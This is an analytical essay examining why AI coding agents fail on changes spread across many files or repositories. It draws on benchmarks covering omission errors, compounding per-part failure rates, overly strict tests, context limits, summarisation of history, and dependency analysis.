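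That happened in at least two of the traced cases. In one, Claude Opus 5 had to move the Rust compiler's build process to a new way of handling warnings. It changed both repositories but didn't update bootstrap.py, a Python script that starts the build. In the other, the best agent had to stop Sentry's libraries from overwriting information attached to messages. It fixed the code for web requests in Python and Ruby, but not the Python code for Celery, which runs background jobs. Shi and colleagues would surely call both incomplete, so some unknown part of the 59% is omission on a smaller scale.

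The tasks also differ, though not much in size. WideSWE's reference changes have a median of 13 files, counting tests and documentation, close to ProMax's average of 15.9. But a refactoring often repeats one simple edit in many places, so the easiest way to fail is to miss one. A feature that spans two or three repositories usually needs different code in each, so an agent has few repositories to forget but many ways to get the code wrong. Wang and colleagues also preferred features with substantial new behaviour over mechanical updates, which probably removed some of the tasks where forgetting was the main risk.

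*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that the choice of tasks alone can change how agents fail. It compares agents' trajectories with gold patches that average only 1.4 files. GPT-5 ran with the same scaffold on both of the following benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, in 68% of its failures, it had edited at least half of the right functions but still produced a wrong patch. On PolyBench Verified, which has tasks in four languages, the figure was 31%. In another 60% of the failures there, GPT-5 had opened fewer than half of the relevant files or read fewer than half of the relevant functions.

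Many of the wrong edits in that study resemble the cycles of editing and undoing on ProMax, with agents reaching the right code and then overwriting or abandoning it. In five attempts, an agent wrote a fix identical to the developers' and later destroyed it. When Kim and colleagues submitted those earlier versions instead, all five passed.

The models might matter too, since ProMax's file counts come from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, which are older than the models in WideSWE. Newer models could leave out fewer files, but a third benchmark makes that unlikely to be the full explanation. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 agents, some of them with GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, on 100 changes that average 65 files. The agents work from design proposals written by a project's community, which describe what a change should achieve but mostly don't specify where to make it.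 The best agents resolved 14% of the changes. Excluding one agent that often ran out of time, they edited on average between 37% and 65% of the existing files that the developers had edited.

Peng and colleagues divided the blame for each failure among several stages of the work, in fractions that add up to one. On average across the 28 agents, failure to locate all the relevant code received 30.9 units of blame and faulty editing received 25.3. But the category for locating code is broad, because it includes any attempt that reaches some of the right files and misses others. Nearly any attempt at a 65-file change will do that.

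A more direct test gave three of the agents a list of the files in the developers' solution and a description of the functions and other interfaces it used. With this information, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex solved 25% of the tasks, up from 3%, and Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 34%, up from 14%. Knowing where to work and what to build evidently helps a lot, although the experiment doesn't separate the two. Even with both, the best agent failed about two-thirds of the tasks.

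LoLBench and WideSWE both tested GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and its results suggest that they disagree less than they appear to. LoLBench attributes 37% of the blame for the agent's failures to locating code, 21% to editing, 21% to checking and 19% to attempts at repair. In WideSWE, 38% of its failures were missed work. Locating code is the largest cause in LoLBench partly because the study splits the remaining blame into several smaller categories, whereas WideSWE puts almost everything else under wrong edits. The close match is partly a coincidence, since missing a file is not the same as missing a repository. Still, about two-fifths is a reasonable first estimate of how often this agent fails because it never saw that some of the work was needed. The true share in WideSWE is probably higher, because it counts files missed inside edited repositories as wrong edits.

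## Is the spread itself to blame, or what comes with it?

Agents might fail at changes spanning many files because they struggle to keep the edits consistent. But these changes also give an agent more chances to make an ordinary mistake, and they tend to involve more lines, more tests and bigger projects. Any of these could lower the agent's score even if the spread itself did no harm.

### More parts, more chances to fail

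Suppose a change has n parts, and an agent gets each one right with probability q, whatever happens on the others. It gets the first two right with probability q × q, the first three with probability q × q × q, and the whole change with probability

P(all n parts right) = qⁿ.

| Success on each part | 1 part | 5 parts | 10 parts | 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
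| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

An agent that gets 95% of parts right would look excellent on one-part fixes and poor on 20-part changes, even though it is equally good at every part. To succeed on 90% of 20-part changes, it would need to get 99.5% of parts right.

The formula may also help explain why gaps on new benchmarks start so wide and then close within months. Raising q from 95% to 99% increases the success rate by four points on a one-part task but by 46 points on a 20-part task. Large gains on large tasks therefore don't prove that agents have learned anything new about coordinating edits.

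The parts of a real change aren't independent, though. In the billing program, one search for send_invoice finds all twelve call sites, and an agent that can fix one can probably fix nearly all of them. An agent that gets 95% of the parts right could complete 95% of 20-part changes if its mistakes all fall in the same few attempts, or none if each mistake falls in a different attempt. The formula's 36% is within that range, so it needs checking against real results.

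### Checking the formula on real changes

WideSWE allows such a check because Wang and colleagues scored each repository separately as well as the whole task. On the 107 tasks that need changes in two repositories, GPT-5.6-sol in Codex completed 63.1% of the repositories. The formula predicts that the agent would solve 0.631² = 39.8% of the tasks, and the agent solved 43.0%.

On the 13 tasks with three repositories, the same agent completed two-thirds of the repositories. If its success in each repository were independent of the others, we would expect it to solve (2/3)³ = 29.6% of the tasks, or about four. It solved five (38.5%). This is weak evidence because the difference is only about one task and all 13 tasks are new features.

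The bug fixes extend the check to all seven agents. There are 60 of them, and each involves exactly two repositories.

| Agent | Repositories completed | Tasks solved, predicted | Tasks solved, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max in Claude Code | 66.7% | 44.4% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 63.3% | 40.1% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol in Codex | 61.7% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code | 60.0% | 36.0% | 38.3% |
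| GPT-5.6-sol in Claude Code | 55.8% | 31.2% | 33.3% |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 52.5% | 27.6% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Claude Code | 26.7% | 7.1% | 21.7% |

For six of the seven agents, the prediction is less than four points too low. Some underestimate is expected, because some tasks are easy in both repositories and others are hard in both. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the exception because its successes mostly came in pairs. It completed 32 repositories, and 26 of them belonged to the 13 tasks it solved.

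The best agent completed 63% of repositories but only 43% of two-repository tasks, and this gap can occur without any loss of skill per repository. Wang and colleagues suggest that coordination may get harder as repositories are added, because this agent solved fewer of the three-repository tasks even though it completed a slightly larger share of their repositories. But independent mistakes alone would produce a bigger drop between two- and three-repository tasks than the one they observed.

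The formula uses the 63% as an input, however, so it can't show whether the agent would complete more repositories by working on each one alone. In the experiment with separate runs, the agent completed 116 of 191 repositories when it worked on each one separately and 118 when it worked on them together. At least for this agent, handling several repositories at once did not lower the overall completion rate.

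Repositories are a coarse unit, though, and the same may not hold for files. Amazon's agent solved about 61% of single-file tasks on SWE-bench Verified but 21% of multi-file ones, a drop that is harder to explain by the number of parts alone. Since 0.61³ is about 0.23, the drop makes sense if a typical multi-file task had three parts, each as hard as an ordinary single-file task. But one file's share of a larger fix is probably easier than a whole fix, which suggests to me that something besides the number of parts was hurting that agent.

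### What predicts failure

Wide changes differ from narrow ones in more than their number of parts. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) analysed 45,769 tasks, mostly in Python, to see which properties are associated with failure. A single agent, the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, had attempted each task nearly five times on average. It solved half of the tasks every time and never solved a third.

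Al-Haque and Johnson described each task with 54 measures of the gold patch, the repository and the wording of the request. They trained statistical models on 80% of the tasks and used them to predict whether the agent had ever solved each remaining task. The best models reached an AUC of 0.863, meaning that for a random pair of one solved and one unsolved task, they would give the solved task the higher chance about 86% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. With the wording of the request alone, the AUC was 0.599.

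Three measures influenced the predictions most: the number of deleted lines, the number of hunks, and the average number of unchanged lines between consecutive hunks. Higher values of each made a prediction of failure more likely. This supports a link between scattered edits and failure, but not necessarily between the number of files and failure, because a patch can have many distant hunks in one long file.

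The total number of files isn't on the list because Al-Haque and Johnson removed it before training, along with entropy, as largely redundant with other measures. They kept the number of source files, but it didn't rank in the top three. File count could still matter, because when measures overlap, their importance to a prediction is split among them.

The mix of tasks may also have inflated the accuracy. Before exclusions, 37,221 tasks came from SWE-Smith, which mostly plants bugs in working code, and 9,764 came from SWE-Rebench, which collects real fixes. If, for illustration, the agent solved 80% of the planted bugs and 20% of the real ones regardless of the patch, a model given only each task's source would reach an AUC of about 0.73. If planted bugs also have fewer hunks, the number of hunks would appear to predict success even if it had no effect. This is an inference, and the true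 rates could be much closer together.

Repositories pose a similar problem. The tasks come from 1,553 repositories, about 29 tasks each, and the random split put tasks from the same repository in both the training and test sets. Measures of the repository alone, such as its number of files and directories, gave an AUC of 0.839, although they contain no information about the change. These measures may work partly by identifying repositories whose tasks were in the training set. Training on some repositories and testing on others, separately for planted and real bugs, would show how much of the accuracy remains without this overlap.

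Shayanfar and colleagues tested more agents, running six combinations of model and scaffold on 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks, for 14,922 runs in all. They compared seven measures of the gold patch with the outcomes. Entropy, which measures how evenly a patch's edits fall across its files, had the strongest association with failure for all six combinations. Its Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was between 0.23 and 0.35. Because there are only two outcomes, squaring V gives the share of the variation in outcomes that entropy accounts for, roughly 5% to 12%.

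Even this may overstate the effect of spread. Shayanfar and colleagues pooled the five benchmarks without adjusting for their differences, and one of them supplies 1,401 of the tasks. Single-file patches dominate the two bug-fix benchmarks, while the other three consist of new features, so comparing low-entropy with high-entropy tasks partly compares bug fixes with features. Entropy is also zero for every single-file patch, so the association may mostly reflect the difference between one file and several, rather than how evenly edits are distributed across files.

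Failed runs also tended to involve code that many other modules import and code that developers had changed often in recent months. These associations were weaker than the one with entropy, but they suggest that wide changes may also fail because they are more likely to reach code that much of the program depends on.

### When many edits are really one

The largest changes are not always the hardest, which suggests that the number of edits is not the main problem. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes 70 refactoring tasks whose gold patches range from 35 to 2,073 changed lines. Success fell as the patches grew, but rose slightly for patches of more than 571 lines, many of which are mass renames.

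A rename may touch a hundred places, but an agent can often make all the edits with one command, so it counts as one part in the formula instead of a hundred. The rise is small, and splitting 70 tasks by size leaves few in each group, but it fits the idea that the number of separate decisions matters more than the number of edited lines.

Size doesn't explain everything below that point either. A refactoring passes only if it passes the tests and a language model judges that it meets every mandatory item on a checklist. The checklists average 17.4 items, some of them optional. An agent that met each of 17 mandatory items 95% of the time would meet all of them only 42% of the time. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 48.6% of the refactorings.

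In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) gave seven agents 199 tasks on one project, a compiler that turns operations on large arrays of numbers into fast code. Many of the tasks require coordinated changes to several of the compiler's components. The table shows the median number of lines that four of the agents changed when they failed and when they succeeded.

| Agent | Failed patches | Successful patches |
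|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 758 | 485 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 774 | 693 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 897 | 808 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 690 | 800 |

On TensorBench, the two strongest agents, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, wrote failed patches only 11% to 12% longer than their successful ones, and Opus 4.6's failed patches were shorter than its successful ones. This is weak evidence against size as a cause of failure, because TensorBench has no gold patches, and the length of an agent's own patch is a poor guide to how much a task required. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* reports that the median model on SWE-bench Verified changes 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, although the ratio is only 1.09 outside test files.

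An agent may also produce a large patch because it is struggling. GPT-5.3-Codex made a median of 13 edits in failed attempts and 5 in successful ones, so repeated repairs may explain much of its gap. The same doubt applies to *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), which finds that pass rates drop as agents edit more files, though less so for newer models.

The length of the request is a better guide to the size of a TensorBench task, because it doesn't grow when an agent struggles. The longest quarter of the requests typically describe changes to several components. GPT-5.5 solved 66% of the tasks in the second-longest quarter and 38% in the longest, while Opus 4.7 rose from 58% to 74%. Each quarter has only about 50 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it would be odd for Opus 4.7 to do best on the longest requests if agents were inherently unable to make wide changes.

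Opus 4.7 failed 70 tasks and GPT-5.5 failed 82. They both failed 31 of the same tasks, close to the 29 or so expected if their failures were unrelated. If spread, or any other property of the tasks, had decided the outcome for both agents, they should have shared many more failures. The grading may explain part of the difference in which tasks they failed, because it uses tests that each agent writes for itself along with the project's existing tests.

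Yan and Kjolstad think many of the shared failures involve changes to how the whole compiler works, while agents do better at adding an operation that fits the existing design. Their list also includes several new storage formats, which is hard to reconcile with Opus 4.7 passing 19 of the 20 tasks in the format category. But the distinction is plausible, since rethinking a shared design may be harder than editing many files that follow an established one.

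### Tests that reject correct work

Some of the measured drop may come from the tests used for grading. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for tests that require details the request doesn't specify. In one Django task, a date-picking form crashes when someone submits an enormous year, and the request is to stop the crash. The hidden test passes only if the fix returns the text "0-0-0". Returning the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, also stops the crash but fails the test.

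Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task when two language models both judged its tests too strict. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the over-strict cases and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. On average, the 30 best submissions to Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen their tests and regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% now passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests on unflagged tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed, so some of the 61% probably reflects tests becoming too lenient. Still, the difference suggests that many of the original failures were correct solutions.

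Over-strict tests could make success fall with spread even if agents made no mistakes. Suppose each part of a change has a 2% chance of having a hidden test requirement that a correct solution violates. A perfect agent would then pass 98% of one-part tasks but only 67% of 20-part tasks, because 0.98²⁰ is about 0.67. The 2% is invented, but SWE-Bench Pro fits this pattern. Its changes are larger and a higher share of its tasks are flagged, even though its requests include more of the names and details that the tests check.

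Tests can also be too weak, which hides failures. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. When the auditors ran all of the developers' tests, 68 turned out to be wrong. The problem looks worse for refactoring. According to Raghavendra and colleagues, every model they compared would pass 60% to 80% of the refactorings if only the tests counted, roughly 15 to 40 points above its pass rate on the checklist. Some of the extra passes are patches that leave old code behind or miss call sites, errors that are more likely in wide changes.

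Strict tests therefore exaggerate the drop, while weak tests hide some of it, and which effect is larger probably differs between benchmarks. Strict tests are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop on WideSWE, because Wang and colleagues reviewed the tests by hand and removed demands that the requests didn't support. For example, one test checked both the type of an error and the wording of its message, and they kept only the check on the type.

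### People make more mistakes in scattered changes too

Researchers found a similar pattern in human work long before coding agents existed, when they studied which commits (the saved changes in a project's history) introduce defects. Al-Haque and Johnson summarise this research as showing that commits are more likely to contain defects when their edits are scattered across files and hunks, and that the amount of changed code matters less consistently.

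A human programmer who edits twenty places also has twenty chances to make a mistake. Human commits share some of the other complications too, such as larger projects and code that much else depends on. So a drop in success on wide changes isn't by itself evidence of a weakness specific to language models.

The rise in failures as changes spread across more files could still be steeper for agents than for programmers. A commit with a defect may do most of what its author intended, whereas a benchmark counts any failed test as total failure, so failure rates from the two kinds of study can't be compared directly. To settle the question, programmers and agents would have to attempt the same narrow and wide changes, with the same tests and enough time to finish.

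## Do agents fail because they cannot hold enough code in view?

A language model can only use what is in its context window, and a change to twenty files involves more code than a change to one. Agents may therefore fail at changes spanning many files because they can't take in enough of the project at once. This could happen in four ways. The project may be too big for the window. It may fit, but the model may use such a long input poorly. The agent may never open the code it needs. Or it may read the right code and then lose what it learned when the scaffold shortens a long session. A bigger window would solve the first problem and postpone the last, but it would do little to help the model use long inputs well or open the right files.

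### How much has to fit

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Stratum*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) counted the tokens in six open-source projects, including 6.2 million in the web framework Django. Across 752 bug fixes in three of the projects, the median fix edited two files. In Django, the edited files plus every file linked to them by an import came to 32 files, or 114,532 tokens. At that average of about 3,600 tokens per file, the edited files in a 20-file change would come to roughly 72,000 tokens.

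| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| All of Django, with documentation and settings | 6,200,000 |
| 20 files to edit | 72,000 |
| Those 20 files and everything directly linked to them, if no links overlap | 1,150,000 |
| Longest input GPT-6 Astra accepts | 922,000 |

The third figure is probably much too high, because files that change together tend to share neighbours. The last figure comes from OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives a total window of 1.05 million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists windows of one million tokens for most of the company's current models.

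Django is more than six times the size of the context window, but the 20 files fill about 8% of it. At the same number of tokens per file, the 65 files of an average LoLBench change would need only about 234,000 tokens.

Agents don't try to load the whole project. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much context GPT-5.6 Sol used on SWE-bench Verified. The context peaked at 18,000 tokens on the median task, and the highest peak on any task was 173,000. Most of those tasks are single-file fixes, so changes spanning many files would use more, but the window has a lot of room left. Window size is probably no longer what stops agents on most 20-file changes.

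### Long inputs

Models can use text poorly even when it fits in their context window. *Tokalator* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which 18 models performed worse as inputs grew, even on simple tasks, and worse still when the input contained distracting material. Researchers call this context rot.

Newer models are much better at finding things in long text. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on an OpenAI retrieval test with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with inputs of up to a million. But retrieving a planted passage is easier than noticing that two functions far apart in the code use different formats for currency codes.

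Loading everything still seems to be a poor way to work. Belcak and colleagues compared it with letting the agent read selectively, using ordinary search commands, on seven sets of long-input tasks. Selective reading improved GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by 1 to 31 points. Claude Opus 4.5's scores changed by −0.4 to +40 points, although some of its gains probably came from inputs too long for its 200,000-token window. Search commands also make counting easy, which helps on some of these tasks but matters less when writing code.

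*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) tests wide changes more directly, using 70 of the 71 multi-file tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model was given the correct places to edit and one attempt at each task, and only the amount of surrounding code varied. Trimmed code used less than a third as many tokens as whole files, and the model solved at least as many tasks with it.

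One small experiment suggests otherwise. Sehgal and colleagues asked Claude Haiku, a small model, to name the faulty file behind eight bugs in two small projects. It succeeded in 14 of 16 trials with the whole project in its context window, but in only 6 of 24 when it had to search. The searches usually failed because the model ran out of its 16 rounds. Seeing the whole project can evidently help a model that searches poorly and has few rounds, if the project is small enough.

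### Finding the right lines

In *SWE-Explore*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested search separately from repair. For each of 848 tasks that agents had solved at least twice, they defined the required code as what the successful runs had read in common, with some corrections. This code averaged 1,578 lines in 4.3 files. Agents then had to name the five most relevant stretches of code for each task without fixing anything. General-purpose agents such as Claude Code and Codex found about 65% of the required files but only 14% to 19% of the required lines.

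The figure for lines looks worse than it is. Counting only the first 500 lines of each answer barely changed the agents' scores, so most answers were probably shorter than that and couldn't have covered all 1,578 lines. The successful runs must also have read some lines they didn't need.

*ContextBench* (2026) measures what agents retrieve while trying to solve a task. Programmers marked the code needed for 1,136 tasks and removed anything redundant. The table shows four models from 2025, run in the same simple scaffold on 500 of those tasks.

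| Model | Needed files retrieved | Needed lines retrieved | Retrieved lines that were needed | Usage drop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 59% | 37% | 0.20 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 61% | 30% | 0.18 | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 66% | 40% | 49% | 0.44 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 31% | 53% | 0.43 | 36.4% |

The two better models retrieved around 60% of the needed lines, far more than SWE-Explore would suggest. The usage drop is the gap between the code an agent inspected and the code it used. Before submitting, each agent had to declare which code it considered essential, but this is an imperfect record of what influenced the patch. Still, Devstral 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro seem to have found a good deal of relevant code and then not used it. More elaborate scaffolds didn't help much. With GPT-5, the simple scaffold retrieved a larger share of the needed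 lines than any of the four others.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether missing code causes failures by hiding everything in a project except selected pieces, then asking GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini for a fix. On the easier tasks, success stayed low when no more than half of the key code was visible, and rose sharply as the visible share went from 50% to 75%. Once 75% was visible, adding random code from the same project made little difference, so missing code did more harm than irrelevant code.

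A jump like this makes sense if a fix needs several pieces of code at once. If it needs three, and each is shown or hidden independently, the agent sees all three 13% of the time when shown half the key code and 42% of the time when shown three quarters. The more pieces a change needs, the more complete the agent's view has to be, which would make changes across many files harder. But this is an extrapolation, because the patches in SWE-Explore modify only 1.4 files on average. On the harder tasks, showing more of the key code made much less difference.

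Benchmarks may also make search look easier than it is in private code. Models are trained on Django and other famous projects, so they may need less searching to find the relevant code. When researchers disguised familiar projects for *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), success dropped by 6.0% to 14.4% and agents spent more of their effort exploring.

Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* attributes most failures to search, but Sourcegraph sells code search. In one refactoring the company chose as an example, an agent with ordinary tools edited two of the seven affected files, while an agent with Sourcegraph's tools found all seven. The overall results are more interesting because some are unfavorable to the product. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tools lowered scores by 0.08 in projects with fewer than 400,000 lines and raised them by 0.26 in projects with 400,000 to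 2 million. The projects in SWE-Explore average about 180,000 lines, so search could matter more in a large company's code than academic benchmarks indicate.

### What a summary leaves out

When the window fills up, most scaffolds have a model summarise the session and then continue from the summary. This is called compaction. *KVMem* (2026) explains why it can't be safe in general. If C(H) is the summary of a history H, two different histories can have the same summary:

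C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂.

In the billing program, an agent might have checked the refund screen in one session and overlooked it in another. "Updated the callers of send_invoice" is a fair summary of both sessions, so an agent continuing from that summary can't tell whether the earlier agent checked the refund screen unless it searches again.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents finish a task after their history is summarised. Its coding tasks were 96 SWE-bench tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. The researchers interrupted a successful run, had a model shrink the history to a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue with only as many steps as the original run had left. With Claude Opus 5 writing the summaries, the agent solved 81.2% of the tasks. The average over twelve summarising models was about 74%.

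This is a harsh test. The coding histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens, so the summaries were a few hundred tokens long, and no real scaffold would need to compact so early. An agent that spends a few extra steps re-reading files can also run out of steps. A further comparison is more informative, because it separates what the summary preserves from what the edited files preserve:

| Work done before the interruption | Starting over | Edited files, no summary | Edited files and summary |
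|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

Much of an agent's progress survives in the repository even if its notes are lost. This helps less with wide changes, because the edited files show what the agent has done but not which call sites it still has to update. The agent must either keep a list of the remaining work in its summary or rebuild it.

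With more generous limits, compaction does little harm. Belcak and colleagues had coding agents summarise their context once it reached a limit of between 12,000 and 36,000 tokens. Across coding and other long tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores changed by between −3.3 and +4.4 points. Even when it had to summarise after every action, it solved 82.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 84.4% with its full history. Neither study reports results by number of files, so the loss on changes spanning many files could be larger than these averages suggest.

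How the agent's history is shortened also matters. The technique in *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) deletes long command outputs instead of summarizing them, and keeps a short record of each command so that the agent can run it again. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% of command-line tasks this way and 55.5% with summaries. With its full history, it solved 59.2%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model given a plausible summary assumes it has all the information and doesn't go back to the files, whereas an obvious gap prompts it to look again.

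Keeping the full history also has a drawback, because it contains each file as it was when the agent read it. *CORVUS* (2026) shows that duplicate and outdated copies pile up, and *StateTape* (2026) points out that the agent's own edits make copies outdated. After the agent adds the currency argument, its history still contains the old send_invoice with two arguments. A change spanning many files creates many such contradictions.

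Developers are moving away from repeated summaries. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announces a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context when the window fills. Sehgal and colleagues tried notes that persist between sessions. Claude Haiku named the faulty file in 6 of 24 trials using search alone, and in 21 of 24 with notes from a stronger model. However, the stronger model had already solved the same eight bugs, so the notes could contain the answers. They did not test whether notes from one task help with the next.

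### When the right code is already in view

The best way to measure how much this matters is to give agents the code they would otherwise have to find. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) gave agents the exact places to edit. *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (2026), which tests agents on hardware designs, gave them the list of files in the reference solution. The table adds the similar experiment on LoLBench. It also includes SWE-Explore, which compares the code Codex selected with all of the key code. The last column gives the net gain as a share of the original failures.

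| Test | Solved without help | Solved with help | Failures cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoLBench, Claude Opus 5 | 14% | 34% | 23% |
| LoLBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 25% | 23% |
| SWE-Explore | 50.3% | 59.7% | 19% |
| ORACLE-SWE, bug fixes | 23.2% | 37.1% | 18% |
| ORACLE-SWE, refactoring | 28.4% | 39.0% | 15% |
| ORACLE-SWE, new features | 13.3% | 21.6% | 10% |
| Hardware designs, Claude Code | 38.6% | 39.9% | 2% |

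Perfect search would therefore prevent between almost none and a quarter of the failures in these tests. The highest figures come from the widest changes, which fits the idea that finding the code matters more as a change spreads, but the LoLBench agents also learned what to build, which could explain some of their improvement. In the hardware test, agents given the file list succeeded in 120 attempts that had failed without it but failed in 113 that had succeeded, partly because they took the list as an instruction to edit every file on it.

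*MobileDev-Bench* (2026) shows that on changes spanning many files, models leave most of the right files unedited even when given all of them. On tasks that required edits to 11 or more files, models edited 2% to 3% of the right files when they had to retrieve the code, and 8% to 35% when they were given those files. Even with this help, no model solved more than 5.69% of the benchmark's tasks.

A lack of background knowledge doesn't seem to explain the failures either. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested the instruction files that many programmers write to explain a project to an agent. Over 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, the files made no measurable difference to correctness. The agents mostly failed at designing the feature and connecting it to the existing code. With only 17 tasks, the study can't rule out a gain of up to about 10 points.

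Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, has millions of lines of code. In an experiment published in May 2026 by CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to fix nine real Kubernetes bugs. It had a search index, a full copy of the code, or both. It often found the right files but failed to connect the changes between them. For a bug in Windows networking, it repaired the central fault in all three set-ups but left out required changes in proxier.go, even though two set-ups included the whole project on disk. Another fix required a function to pass an error up to its caller, and the caller to tolerate that error. In all three set-ups, the model suppressed the error where it arose and left the caller unchanged.

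Nine bugs is a small sample, and the grading compared each patch with the developers' own instead of running tests, so an unusual but working design could score lower. The five-minute limit can't explain much, though. The agents took less than two and a half minutes on average, so they usually stopped early, treating the work as finished.

More context would help an agent that never found the refund screen or lost track of it in a summary, but not one that had the right code open and either didn't change it or changed it wrongly.

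## Do agents fail because they do not know what depends on what?

A programmer who has worked on the billing program for years knows that the refund screen sends invoices. An agent new to the code has to find that out, or it won't update the refund screen. If this is a common reason for failure, agents should do much better with a tool that lists what depends on what. Researchers have built several such tools and run agents with and without them.

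### Following the links

Change-impact analysis means finding out what else has to change when one piece of code does. For the billing program it would go like this:

1. Build a graph of the program. Every function, class and file is a point, with a link wherever one calls, imports or inherits from another, or uses a type that another defines.
2. Start at send_invoice, the function that gets the new argument.
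3. Follow the links backwards to everything that relies on it. This gives the 12 call sites.
4. Decide for each one whether it must change. With a new mandatory argument, all of them must.
5. Repeat from every piece of code that has to change.

The last step can make the job much bigger. Suppose the refund screen calls send_invoice from a function named issue_refund, which now has to pass a currency. If issue_refund can read the currency from the customer's record, its callers don't have to change. If it can't, it needs a currency argument of its own, and everything that calls it has to be updated too.

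The graph is quick to build. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a build time of 133 seconds for a version of Django with 367,000 lines. Step 4 takes judgement, which a language model can help with. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a tool that first lists candidates by static analysis, which examines code without running it. A language model then refines the list, counting a piece of code as affected only if the first edit requires it to be created or modified.

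### What a search for the name misses

Most agents search the files for the text "send_invoice" instead of building a graph. The search finds the function, its 12 calls and the sample in the documentation. It also finds irrelevant matches, such as old comments and a separate function called resend_invoice. The table compares this search with a basic call graph and a compiler.

| Link to send_invoice | Text search | Call graph | Compiler |
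|---|---|---|---|
| A direct call | Found | Found | Error |
| A call through a variable that holds the function | Finds where the variable is set, but not the call | Sometimes found | Usually an error |
| A name that the program assembles as it runs, from "send_" and "invoice" | Missed | Usually missed | No error |
| The nightly job's list of arguments | Found if the file names the function | Missed | No error |
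| The sample call in the documentation | Found | Missed | No error |
| An accounting program that reads the invoices and assumes euros | Missed | Missed | No error |

The accounting program is the hardest case because it never calls send_invoice and may be in another repository. The two programs are connected only by an agreement about what an invoice record contains, which may not be written down.

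A graph can include some of these links. Lin and colleagues tried a denser version that also recorded which code reads which settings and where data flows. It helped the agent solve a few tasks with hidden dependencies that it otherwise failed (3 of 274 on one benchmark and 15 of 500 on another), but it made the agent read more text and didn't improve the overall results. Their basic graph for Python deliberately leaves out calls that the analysis can't verify, so what it lists is reliable but incomplete.

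Programmers usually get this information from a language server, a program that analyses code for their editor. *SWE-Master* (2026) explains that Microsoft introduced a standard way for editors to use these servers to find where a function is defined or list everything that refers to it. Agents can make the same requests, but the results aren't always complete. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, found that one Python server returned 5 references to a function for which another returned 14. Even the better server returned only the function's own definition until Xu opened all the source files. An agent that trusted that result would conclude that nothing else used the function.

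### Letting the compiler list the missed edits

In Java or Go, an agent can easily find the direct calls by adding the argument and compiling the program. The compiler reports the file name and line number of each call that no longer matches, and the agent can fix these calls until none are left. But the compiler checks only the number and types of the arguments in a call, so if countries and currencies are both stored as text, a call that passes the country as the currency still compiles.

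For this to work, the scaffold has to let the program be broken for a while. After the first edit to send_invoice, nothing will compile until the agent has updated the callers. *RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that 78.4% of the attempts it classified ran into an error while editing, often because the change required a temporarily broken state. Some scaffolds of the time rejected any edit that caused an error, which helps with small bug fixes but can make a change across several files impossible.

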